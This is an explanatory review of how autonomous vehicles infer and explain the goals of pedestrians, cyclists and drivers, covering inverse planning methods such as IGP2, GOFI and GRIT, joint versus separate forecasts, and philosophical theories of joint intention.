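# How autonomous vehicles infer and explain the goals of other road users, singly and jointly

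## What it means to attribute goals to other road users

A self-driving car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and other automated cars. It needs to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds, and estimating what they are trying to do can improve that forecast. Researchers call this *goal recognition*, which means inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. The same estimate can also help explain why the car braked if a passenger or an investigator asks afterwards. The *ego vehicle* is the car whose driving is under discussion, and a *road user* is anyone else in traffic.

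Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a crossing without traffic lights. A parent and a child of about five stand at the kerb, a cyclist approaches along the edge of the road, and an oncoming driver is slowing down. A human driver would quickly infer what each of them is trying to do. The parent is waiting for a safe gap. The child wants to cross too, and will most likely go when the parent goes. The cyclist would prefer not to slow down and may pass before anyone steps out. The oncoming driver has probably seen the parent and child and means to let them cross. The human driver would also consider the parent and child as a pair, expecting them to cross together or wait together, and expecting the parent to go after the child if the child bolts, even without a safe gap.

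A *desire* is a state of affairs that an observer thinks someone wants, such as being across the road. An *intention* is a desire that the person is committed to acting on now. A parent who has stopped at the kerb to finish a phone call may have the desire without the intention, and the ego vehicle can drive on. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) lists commitment as one of three ways people distinguish intentions from desires. The second is that intentions result from reasoning, while desires are inputs to it. The third is that people can intend only their own actions but can want anything, including for an oncoming driver to stop.

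A *goal*, in the narrow sense needed for goal recognition, is the particular end state that a method assigns to a road user, such as a spot on the far kerb for the child or the exit straight ahead for the cyclist. A *joint intention* is an intention that two or more agents share to do something together. Two strangers about to cross from the same kerb have similar but separate intentions, not a joint one. The parent's case is awkward for Malle's rule about own actions because the parent seems to intend that both parent and child get across, and theories of joint intention differ on how to explain this.

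### One forecast each, or one for the pair

The extra conclusion about the pair has a counterpart in driving software's forecasts. A *marginal prediction* covers one road user separately. A *joint prediction* gives probabilities to combinations, such as parent and child both stepping out or only the child doing so. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes marginal predictors as in effect averaging over everything the other road users might do, so they cannot represent how one person's movement relates to another's.

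Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of ways for one agent to model another, state the underlying assumption exactly. Write H for the observations so far, and a₁ and a₂ for the next actions of two agents. The agents choose independently if

P(a₁, a₂ | H) = P(a₁ | H) × P(a₂ | H)

and otherwise their choices are correlated. Say that the parent and the child each have a 60 per cent chance of stepping out in the next two seconds. Those two numbers are compatible with very different pictures of the crossing:

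| What happens | Separate forecasts, multiplied | A joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both step out | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Only the parent steps out | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Only the child steps out | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Neither steps out | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The figures are invented, but the same point applies to real ones. Both columns give the same probabilities for each person but different probabilities for what the two do together. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives a nearly even chance that the two split up and only a 16 per cent chance that the crossing stays clear, compared with 38 per cent in the joint forecast.

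Albrecht and Stone note that agents who are independent in this sense may still react to each other, because each can see what the other has already done, which is part of H. The formula therefore covers a parent who starts forward half a second after the child did, but not two people who step off at the same moment because they have agreed to.

Joint forecasts are also harder to make. The obvious shortcut is to combine several candidate futures for each road user. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out that K futures for each of A road users make K^A combinations, so six futures for each of the four people at the crossing would make 1,296. In some of those, people run into each other, and the confidence in each separate future doesn't reliably rank the combinations.

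A good joint forecast does not show that anyone holds a joint intention, though. The oncoming driver slows as the pair steps out, so their actions are correlated too, but the driver is only making room for them.

Research on how people and automated cars interact has mostly looked at one person at a time. In *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?*, Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues (2025) discussed this with 15 attendees of a conference on automotive interfaces. In the group that discussed modelling, participants argued that copying a model of one pedestrian several times would not capture a group crossing the street. Some thought that treating a crowd like a fluid might be enough to model general patterns of movement, while others replied that a child darting into the road calls for a model of the individual. None of the 19 people who filled in the accompanying questionnaire regularly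 did research with several road users at once, and about three quarters named the complexity of such research as a barrier. These are expert opinions from a small, self-selected group, but they are consistent with the literature's focus on one person at a time.

### Where a goal enters the driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design of driving software as a chain of modules. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. A planning module uses these forecasts to choose a safe path for the autonomous vehicle, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), planning usually means choosing a route to the destination, then a behaviour, such as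 yielding at a crossing, and then the exact motion. Many newer systems train these parts together because, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a prediction module built separately may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively. The robotaxi company Waymo has partly adopted this approach. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a single component, the World Decoder, that both predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate paths for the car.

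Such a system can represent a goal as an explicit variable. The software then keeps a list of the cyclist's possible goals, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as the cyclist moves. In inverse planning, a goal is judged more probable the closer the observed movement is to the best plan for reaching it. The goal may instead be implicit in the hidden features of a learned model. Guan and colleagues mention one system, World4Drive, that builds "intention-aware" internal representations of the scene. The numbers in such representations may well carry information about where the cyclist is heading, without any single number representing it.

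The remaining possibility is that someone adds the goal afterwards, as a label. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) took 830 recorded drives and wrote by hand a set of desires that might explain the driving, such as letting a pedestrian cross or keeping to the lane. They then used a policy graph, a graph of simplified situations and actions with probabilities counted from the recordings, to calculate how likely the vehicle was to fulfil each desire. They label only the ego vehicle's desires and leave those of other road users to future work.

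Where a system represents another road user's goal can affect whether a later explanation can cite it. Guan and colleagues distinguish signals that developers use only in training from interfaces that stay visible while the car drives. If a label such as "about to cross" is used only to train the network, the car may brake at the right moment but have no record of a goal for an explanation to cite.

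### Predicting with a goal, explaining with a goal

An attributed goal can help predict what a road user will do and help explain what the ego vehicle did in response. A goal that is useful for prediction may not be useful for explanation, and vice versa.

If a cyclist is in a lane with a barrier on either side, the goal "the far end of the lane" will predict the cyclist's path almost perfectly, because there is nowhere else to go. For the same reason, it is a poor account of what the cyclist wants. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, identifies this problem in the method just described. The method defines "intention" as the probability that the agent reaches a desired situation and does the desired thing there. That probability combines how much the agent favours the outcome with how easy the surroundings make it, so a high value may come from either or both.

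A goal attribution can also explain well but predict poorly. "They wanted to cross" is a decent explanation of why the ego vehicle stopped for the parent and child, but it is nearly useless as a forecast because it was just as true during the half minute they stood waiting.

An explanation can also fail because the right goal is missing from the list of candidates. In one of the recorded drives that Montese and colleagues examined, another car cut in and the recording vehicle braked hard. Their list did not include avoiding a collision, so the best explanation the method could give was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, by a negligible amount. The same problem could arise with pedestrians. If software assigned each person separately a goal of either "cross" or "wait", it could not explain why a parent would suddenly step backwards to pull a child away from the kerb.

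Language models raise a different problem. In Waymo's 2026 slides on its driving model, written rationales are among the outputs of the component that handles images and language. Guan and colleagues count a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of systems that reason in words. A sentence about yielding to a family could be fluent and describe the family accurately, yet have played no part in the car's decision to brake.

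People seem to want explanations to include purposes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenes, and 382 others to judge such explanations. The judges rated explanations that gave the purpose of an action above counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. It made no difference whether they believed a person or a computer was driving. These purposes were the vehicle's own, so the result does not show how much mentioning pedestrians' goals would improve an explanation.

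### How people explain what others do

Much of this work draws on Malle's account of everyday explanation, which starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. On this account, people call an action intentional when the agent had a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of doing so. People seldom check all five conditions, but Malle treats them as what settles a dispute over whether an action was intentional.

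How people explain behaviour depends on whether they see it as intentional. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) describe how people explain unintentional behaviour by causes and intentional behaviour mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent decided to act. If the cyclist swerves, a gust of wind catching the front wheel would be a cause, while wanting to get past before the child steps out would be a reason. The reason has the form of a small practical argument: the cyclist wanted to keep moving, believed that going wide would allow it, and therefore went wide. Sometimes people also explain what produced the reasons, as when someone remarks that couriers always ride like that.

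Malle and colleagues point out that a reason explanation stops making sense if the agent was unaware of the reason. At the crossing, for example, "The oncoming driver slowed because people were waiting" presupposes that the driver saw them. If the driver was looking for a house number instead, the slowing would look the same for a second or two but support quite a different forecast. A goal alone also leaves out the agent's beliefs. A child who runs because the ego vehicle seems to have stopped has the same goal as a child who waits, but a different belief about the vehicle.

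People cite reasons for what a group does jointly at least as readily as for what one person does. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, distinguishes aggregate groups, whose members happen to do the same thing independently, from jointly acting groups, whose members decide and act together. He and Matthew O'Laughlin ran an experiment in which people wrote explanations for actions by each kind of group and by individuals. Reasons made up 81 per cent of the explanations for jointly acting groups, 71 per cent for individuals and 62 per cent for aggregate groups, and a follow-up found the same order with wider gaps. The participants read written descriptions, however, whereas a driver must first work out from posture and movement that two people at the kerb are a pair.

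Attributing goals to road users does not require a view of what is actually in their minds. Malle argues that people ascribe mental states by combining perceptual cues, context and assumptions about the kind of agent they are observing, without looking for a physical substrate, and that they do this for companies and computers as well as for each other. A planner that assigns the goal "far kerb" to a child is predicting movement, and the prediction may be good even if the child is thinking only about a dog on the other side. An explanation that mentions the goal can easily seem to claim more. A message that the car stopped because the child wanted to cross sounds to a passenger like a fact about the child, although the software only estimated a probability that the child was heading for the far kerb.

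### Kinds of evidence

In simulation, the experimenter sets every driver's goal beforehand, so researchers can score an inference against the true goal, but simulated drivers behave only as their programmers supposed drivers do. Philosophers and theorists can work out, without observing or simulating any drivers, what would have to be true of the parent and child for their intention to be joint. They can also work out when two different sets of intentions would produce the same movements, so that nobody could tell them apart by watching alone. Recorded traffic shows real behaviour, but a recording of someone at a kerb does not include what they wanted, and any intention label on it is somebody's judgement or a reading of what the person did next.

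Experiments with people can establish which goals observers attribute to others and when they see several agents as a team, whether or not the observers are right. Tests of explanation methods can check whether a stated goal matches what the planner computed. The incident, recall and crash records of deployed vehicles are the only evidence about whole systems in public use. They are also the least specific evidence, because nobody can tell from a crash rate whether a wrongly inferred goal contributed to the crashes.

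## Simulation studies: inferring each driver's goal separately

A route planner starts with a goal and searches for efficient actions that reach it. Inverse planning infers the goal from the actions. Autonomous-driving researchers took the method from two papers, one in psychology and one in automated planning.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another's actions. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

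P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent did anything. The term before it, the likelihood, comes from a model of an agent who usually takes the most efficient way to the goal but sometimes strays. The parameter β sets how rarely the agent strays, so a small detour is strong evidence against a goal when β is high but is treated as noise when β is low.

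Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and asked which goal it was heading for. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, people doubted that it was heading for the goal on the far side of the gap. They doubted this much less when the dot took the same path around a solid wall. The model reproduces this pattern because going around is wasteful only if there is a shortcut.

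A model with one fixed goal per dot had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers, and a model in which the goal could change along the way had a correlation of 0.97. When people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment, the correlation was 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. A rule that picked whatever the dot had last moved towards did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, at 0.96 and 0.91. The driving planners that followed nonetheless assume one fixed goal per driver, which is simpler and may be adequate for the few seconds a car spends approaching a junction.

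*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) presents a method for recognising an agent's goal without first writing a library of every plan the agent might follow. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so a slight detour ruled out every goal, including the agent's own. The new method runs an ordinary planner twice for each goal, once to find the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the most efficient plan that doesn't. The more efficient the first plan is compared with the second, the more likely the observed actions are under that goal.

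The method was accurate but slow. In one test, an agent was arranging lettered blocks into one of 20 words, and the program had to identify the word. With a planner guaranteed to find an optimal plan, the true word was always among the top candidates, but each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes on average. A greedy planner took under a minute but missed the true word in about a quarter of the problems, even when given every move.

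### The IGP2 planner

In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) built inverse planning into a driving system called IGP2. Most of them worked at the self-driving company Five AI and the University of Edinburgh. IGP2 assumes that every other car is heading for one of a short list of goals and gets there by a sequence of manoeuvres from a fixed set.

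The software first lists candidate goals for each car in view, based on the road layout. These are the visible end of the road the car is on and of each road that connects to it. The manoeuvres are following the lane, changing lane to the left or right, turning left or right, giving way, and stopping. A search over single manoeuvres would require many steps, so IGP2 bundles them into *macro actions*. "Exit right", for example, means following the lane to the turning, giving way to traffic on the relevant lanes, and then turning.

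For each goal, the software then uses A*, a standard search method, to look for the fastest sequence of macro actions from each of two starting points. The search from where the ego vehicle first saw the car gives the drive that an ideal driver with that goal would have made. The search from the car's current position gives the best way to finish, which the software joins to the path the car has actually taken. After smoothing the speeds, the software scores both complete drives with a reward that combines journey time, jerkiness, path curvature and distance from the vehicle in front.

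Write r̂ for the reward of the ideal drive and r̄ for the reward of the drive that includes the observed path. The likelihood of what the car did, if it has that goal, is

L = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

If a driver has so far driven optimally towards a goal, r̄ equals r̂ and L is 1. Actions that don't help reach that goal, such as an unnecessary lane change, lower r̄ below r̂ and move L towards zero. The posterior probabilities are each goal's likelihood multiplied by its prior, rescaled to add up to 1. Albrecht and colleagues set β to 1 and gave all goals equal priors.

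Suppose that a car ahead moves from the left lane to the right lane shortly before an exit on the right. If its driver wants the exit, the move was nearly ideal, with a shortfall (r̂ − r̄) of 0.2. If the driver wants to go straight on, the lane change achieved nothing, and the shortfall is 2.2. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is IGP2's:

| Goal | Shortfall | Likelihood | Posterior |
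|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.2 | exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.93 ≈ 0.88 |
| Straight on | 2.2 | exp(−2.2) ≈ 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.93 ≈ 0.12 |

The result depends considerably on the chosen settings. Halving β lowers the probability of the exit to 0.73. Keeping β at 1 but using a prior that nine in ten cars go straight on lowers it to 0.45.

The posterior also gives only the relative probabilities of the goals on the list. If both shortfalls were ten points larger, perhaps because the driver is looking for a driveway that isn't on the list, the probabilities would still be 0.88 and 0.12. A high probability for one goal therefore doesn't show that any of the listed goals explains the driving well.

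IGP2's formula has another quirk because it measures waste against the ideal drive. If the car has been in the right lane all along, and either lane would do for going straight on, neither goal has a shortfall, so the formula leaves them at 50 per cent each. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would favour the exit by up to two to one, because only a driver who wants the exit has to be in that lane.

The last step is to choose what the ego vehicle should do. IGP2 uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out sequences of actions in a fast internal simulation and keeps a running score for each. Once a second, it runs 30 simulations. At the start of each one, it draws a current manoeuvre, a goal and a path for every other car, in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, the car ahead would take the exit in about 26 of the 30 runs and go straight on in the other 4. The ego vehicle then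 tries up to five macro actions in a row. A run that reaches the ego vehicle's goal earns the reward for that drive. A run scores −1 if it ends in a crash or uses up its five actions without reaching the goal. IGP2 then carries out the first macro action with the best estimated score.

### Driving times and a surprise

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenarios, running 100 instances of each with varied starting positions and speeds for the cars. In one, the ego vehicle follows a car that moves over to exit. In another, it waits to join a road while an approaching car slows and stops. A driver going straight on would have no reason to stop, so IGP2 infers that the driver wants to turn and is waiting for an oncoming car to pass. The ego vehicle can pull out during that pause. The other two scenarios involve entering a roundabout that another car is about to leave, and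 merging into a queue at a traffic light.

The table gives average driving times in seconds. "Likeliest goal only" is a version of IGP2 that treats the most probable goal and path as certain. "Constant speed" drops goal recognition and assumes each car will finish its current manoeuvre and then hold its speed. "Conservative" does the same but always waits until every oncoming car with priority has passed.

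| Scenario | IGP2 | Likeliest goal only | Constant speed | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that exits | 5.97 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road | 7.24 | 7.23 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 8.36 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 10.40 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

Goal recognition saved no time when the ego vehicle was following the exiting car, because every planner eventually changed lanes. When the ego vehicle had to find a gap, goal recognition saved two to six seconds compared with the conservative planner. IGP2 and the conservative planner also drove ten routes in each of two invented towns, with eight other cars nearby at any time. Both finished every route, and IGP2 was substantially faster.

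Using only the most likely goal was slightly faster still at the roundabout and in the queue. To test the risk of doing so, Albrecht and colleagues changed those two scenarios so that the other car slowed down as before but then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. The version that used only the most likely goal crashed in 2 to 3 per cent of these runs, each time because the other car drove into the ego vehicle. The full version, which kept some probability on the other goals, had no crashes.

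That is a good argument for planning with the whole distribution, but it doesn't show how often either version would crash on a real road. That rate would depend on how often real drivers slow down as if to exit and then don't.

The simulation also suited IGP2's goal recognition. The simulated drivers used hand-written rules to choose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 assumes, and IGP2 received each car's current manoeuvre from a simulated detector that always gave the correct one a probability of 90 per cent. The test wasn't completely circular, since the drivers followed rules of thumb rather than the optimal plans that IGP2 searches for. Still, the rising probability of the true goal shows only that the inference works when drivers behave roughly as IGP2 assumes, and the test doesn't measure how often real drivers behave that way.

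### One driver at a time

IGP2 samples each car's goal separately. If two friends are driving in convoy and each looks equally likely to take the exit or go straight on, they would take different routes in half of the internal simulations. The simulated cars keep their distance from whatever is in front, but this doesn't link their goals.

The search for a car's best plan makes stronger simplifications, assuming that every other vehicle follows its lane at constant speed and leaving out collision checks. The modelled driver can wait for a gap but can't expect anyone to make one. The model therefore can't represent a driver who pulls out because somebody has flashed their headlights.

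In the queue scenario, the car behind the gap yields by stopping short to leave room. None of the ordinary goals would make that sensible, so once the car is stationary the software adds a *stopping goal*, which consists of the car's present position and a speed of zero. Albrecht and colleagues interpret this as the driver wanting the ego vehicle to merge, as a person probably would. But the goal itself doesn't include the ego vehicle. A driver who had stopped to look at a phone would be assigned the same goal, and might set off again without checking whether anyone had moved into the gap.

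Inverse planning can represent goals that concern another agent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people recognise that one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance in getting up a hill. The model places both agents in one planning problem and lets one agent's goal refer to the other's. A driver who makes room for another could count as helping in this sense. IGP2 uses a simpler scheme, in which every goal is a place to reach or to stop.

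### When the other driver can see more

On a street, the observer and the agent often know different facts about the starting situation, whereas Ramírez and Geffner assumed that they know the same ones. For example, suppose a car has stopped just before a junction, leaving a gap in front of it. The driver may be letting the ego vehicle in, or may want to turn right and be waiting for an oncoming car that a building hides from the ego vehicle. If the software doesn't consider a hidden car, it will treat the waiting as evidence that the driver doesn't want to turn.

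Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended IGP2's recogniser to deal with this. Their algorithm, GOFI, computes a likelihood for each combination of a goal and a set of hidden objects, again by comparing the best possible drive with the one observed. Here is the junction with invented shortfalls, β = 1, equal priors for the two goals and a prior of 0.1 for a hidden car, which is the prior that Hanna and colleagues used:

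| Driver's goal | Hidden car? | Prior | Shortfall | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | No | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Leave a gap | Yes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Turn right | No | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| Turn right | Yes | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

A recogniser that ignored hidden cars would give turning right a probability of about 3 per cent. Here it gets 14 per cent, and the probability of a hidden car doubles to about 20 per cent, which ought to make the ego vehicle more cautious about the gap. The stopped car provides evidence about something the ego vehicle can't see. The goal and the hidden car also have to be estimated jointly. Multiplying 0.14 by 0.20 gives 0.03 for "turning right with a hidden car", a quarter of the correct figure. Multiplying separate forecasts for the parent and child at the kerb led to the same kind of error.

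Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, one of which had a pedestrian crossing behind the car visible to the ego vehicle. In all four, the probability GOFI assigned to the hidden object rose as it observed more of the visible car's behaviour. Goal recognition alone always assigned the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did, and in one scenario it settled on the wrong goal. Among the methods without privileged information, GOFI completed the largest share of runs without a collision. In the three scenarios where the ego vehicle could eventually see the hidden object, GOFI avoided every collision, while goal recognition alone still had some because the planner revised its decision only once a second.

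In two control scenarios with an empty blind spot, plain goal recognition identified the goal better than GOFI, because GOFI still considered the possibility that something was hidden there. GOFI's computation also grows quickly. With three candidate goals and four places where something might be hidden, it has to compute 96 plans for a single car, although it can do so in parallel. GOFI links each driver's goal to what may be hidden, but it still infers the goals of different drivers separately.

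### Decision trees that a solver can check

Planning to every goal for every car takes time, and its results are hard to guarantee in advance. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the planning with decision trees trained on recorded traffic from three German junctions and a roundabout. It has one tree for each combination of a goal and the way to reach it, such as going straight on or turning left. Each tree is a series of simple tests of things like the car's speed, its angle in the lane, whether it is in the correct lane for the goal, and how far away the oncoming traffic is.

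Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every test. In one example, the car is in the correct lane to go straight on, which nearly doubles the likelihood of that goal (a weight of 1.97), but it points slightly to the left, which reduces the likelihood to 0.29 (a weight of 0.30). A reader can follow these steps to see why the tree gave going straight on a low likelihood. The lane test also captures the kind of evidence that IGP2's formula misses when a driver stays in the lane that an exit requires.

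Trees this simple can be translated into logical formulas. Brewitt and colleagues gave the formulas to an automated solver, which either proves that a property holds for every possible input or finds a counterexample. At one junction, the solver proved that a car in the left-turn lane always gets "turn left" as its most probable goal. The matching claim for the straight-on lane failed. The counterexample was a car in that lane, 78 metres from its goal and angled left, with a speed of zero and an acceleration of −1, a combination that a real car could show for an instant at most. GRIT gave "straight on" a probability of only 0.20. The solver then proved a weaker claim, that this probability never falls below 0.2.

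Across all four sites, the solver proved for 43 of 47 trees that being in the correct lane never lowers a goal's likelihood. For 44 of 47, it proved that when a driver has stopped and there is no stopped car in front, an oncoming car never makes a crossing goal less likely. These proofs rule out certain absurd predictions by the trees, which is useful in a safety-critical system, but they don't guarantee what a driver will do, since someone in the left-turn lane can still go straight on.

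GRIT was about as accurate as a neural network at two of the sites and slightly less accurate at the others. The comparison also tested IGP2's recogniser on real driving, where it did worse than both. It was too slow to run in real time, and it sometimes found no plan to the car's true goal and so gave that goal a probability of zero. This happened in about 1 per cent of samples at the roundabout and at one junction, 7 per cent at another junction and 10 per cent at the third. Brewitt and colleagues had left out the stopping manoeuvre and changed the reward, so the version they tested was not quite the one used in the simulations. Even so, the simulations gave little reason to expect this failure in as many as 10 per cent of samples.

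*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the Edinburgh group's work, describes GRIT's limits. GRIT assumes that the ego vehicle sees everything relevant, and it needs trees trained beforehand for each location. The group designed a successor, OGRIT, to handle hidden areas and unfamiliar junctions. The overview also lists automatic explanation as a next step for IGP2, whose first explanations were captions the researchers wrote.

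### Inattentive drivers and pedestrians

More recent work has relaxed the assumption that drivers act almost optimally. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who plans well but uses a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. Whether the driver includes an object depends on how useful it is for planning, a penalty for each object attended to, and the driver's habits. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to overlook ice.

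Their method assumes the driver's reward is known and infers the habits, whereas IGP2 assumes the driver has a complete view of the road and infers the goal. The difference matters because an oversight can look like a preference. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice, then fitted a standard model that assumes full attention and infers hidden rewards. The model's best explanation was that the driver found driving on ice rewarding, and the resulting behaviour was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

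Banerjee and colleagues then tested the method on ten scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data. It reliably recovered the differing habits of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. An ego vehicle rarely has another driver in view for that long. The surrounding cars replayed recorded human paths, but the drivers' own behaviour was synthetic, and they name validation on human behaviour as an important next step. In their simpler grid-world tests, the habits with the worst consequences were the hardest to detect. Ignoring parked cars has such bad consequences that even a driver inclined to do it will usually notice them, and so drives much like everyone else.

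Related work infers what drivers care about as well as where they are going. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward that would make someone's behaviour sensible, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, treats it as a close relative of inverse planning. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses it to estimate how each surrounding driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, and from that the driver's "social value orientation", roughly how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests. This could distinguish a courteous driver from a pushy one, but it still describes one driver at a time and models each as an optimal planner. Outside traffic, *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which mental states to include in the model, which the designers of IGP2 and GOFI made by hand.

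Pedestrians are harder to fit into this framework because they have no lanes and few fixed manoeuvres. *HiVAE* (2026) infers which destination, such as a dining hall or dormitory, simulated pedestrians are walking to on a map of a university campus. It uses 100 walkers with different habits and 1,000 walks for each. Knowing a pedestrian's destination is little help in predicting whether they will step off the kerb in the next two seconds. The program also generated each walk separately, so the data include no people walking together.

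*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) deals with pedestrians the ego vehicle can't see properly, and takes almost the opposite approach. Before planning, the software temporarily adds a hypothetical surge forward, reversal or freeze to its estimate of the pedestrian. The planner can then prepare for a child who bolts without finding a goal that would make bolting rational. That seems sensible for safety, but it provides less material for an explanation, because the software assigns no purpose to the hypothetical surge.

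The problem of simulated agents that behave in ways that suit the recogniser also arises with pedestrians. The walkers in *HiVAE* always took the shortest path, which the paper calls a key limitation. In the next version, they take one of the five shortest paths, favouring the shorter ones. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for goal recognition in general, building test data from several plans for each goal. This should make recognisers less dependent on the kind of plan one planner tends to produce. It will not produce a walker who stops partway to wait for a friend, because waiting isn't part of a short path to any destination on the map.

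## Philosophy and game theory: adjusting to others versus acting together

A person who waits for a friend and a driver who brakes for a stranger both adjust to someone else, but only the first is acting together with the other person. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, draw the same contrast within traffic. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but we wouldn't call this teamwork. When drivers travel as a convoy, however, the group seems to act more like a single agent with a goal of its own.

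Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what distinguishes the convoy from ordinary traffic. Game theorists can often leave this difference out of their models by assuming that each driver does whatever is best given what the others do.

### What holds a convoy together

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with a convoy that fails. Driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that A doesn't know where B lives after all. A rational agent gives up a goal that looks impossible, so A could speed away and leave B puzzled. Even if both drivers are considerate, when B pulls over because of a fault in the car, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

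The remedy that Levesque and colleagues propose is to change what it takes to drop the goal. One person committed to a goal keeps it until they believe that they have reached it, that they never will, or that their reason for it has gone. Two people are *jointly committed* to a goal if:

1. they mutually believe that they have not reached it yet;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want to reach it; and
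3. until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that they never will, or that the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each has at least a *weak goal* of reaching it.

Two people mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. A person has a weak goal if they still want to reach the goal, or if they have privately discovered that it is achieved or impossible and want that to be mutually believed. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, extend the second condition to someone who discovers that the reason for the goal no longer holds.

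So when B recognises the road, B must let A know, for instance by signalling, before going home. A can keep leading without constantly checking what B is thinking, because B would have signalled if there were no longer any point. Cohen and Levesque describe this robustness against misunderstanding as what people get in return for the overhead of teamwork. In their theory, people with a joint intention are jointly committed to doing something while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

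The definition is demanding. It assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is optimistic for two cars that have lost sight of each other. It also rules out joint commitment if either partner is suspicious of the other's goals, or even believes that the other is suspicious.

### Rival accounts of joint intention

Levesque and colleagues build joint commitment out of ordinary beliefs and goals, and the philosopher Michael Bratman takes a similar approach. On his account, a parent and child are crossing the road together if each intends that the two of them cross, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, their plans mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two plans mesh if both could succeed. The parent's plan to walk slowly meshes with the child's plan to step only on the white stripes, but a plan to use a footbridge would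 not. Bratman thus allows people to intend what they and someone else will do, which Malle's rule that people can intend only their own actions seemed to forbid.

*Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) explains why, to act together, each person must intend to act by way of the other's intention. Two gangsters who force each other at gunpoint to walk both intend that the two of them walk, but they aren't walking together in the ordinary sense. A parent who carries a struggling child across the road isn't crossing together with the child in that sense either.

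Butterfill also describes a possible counterexample to Bratman. Two enemies are handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, and each wants both of them to go over a cliff. Each had planned to force the other at gunpoint, but then finds the gun unnecessary because the other has a matching intention. Bratman's conditions seem to hold, yet each is only exploiting the other. Butterfill doesn't consider this decisive, since a defender of Bratman could insist that the enemies are in fact acting together.

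John Searle argues that no combination of individual intentions and beliefs amounts to a joint intention. He takes "we intend" to be a basic kind of mental state that each participant has in their own head. If one cook stirs a sauce while another pours, the first cook intends that *we* make the sauce by means of *my* stirring. Similarly, the parent would intend that "we" cross by means of the parent leading the way, and would not have to intend the child's steps.

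Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed to acting as a single body would. She uses "joint commitment" differently from Levesque and colleagues, to mean a commitment that isn't made up of personal commitments and that creates obligations. To form one, each person must openly express readiness to take part, and this must be common knowledge. A parent holding out a hand and a child taking it might be enough.

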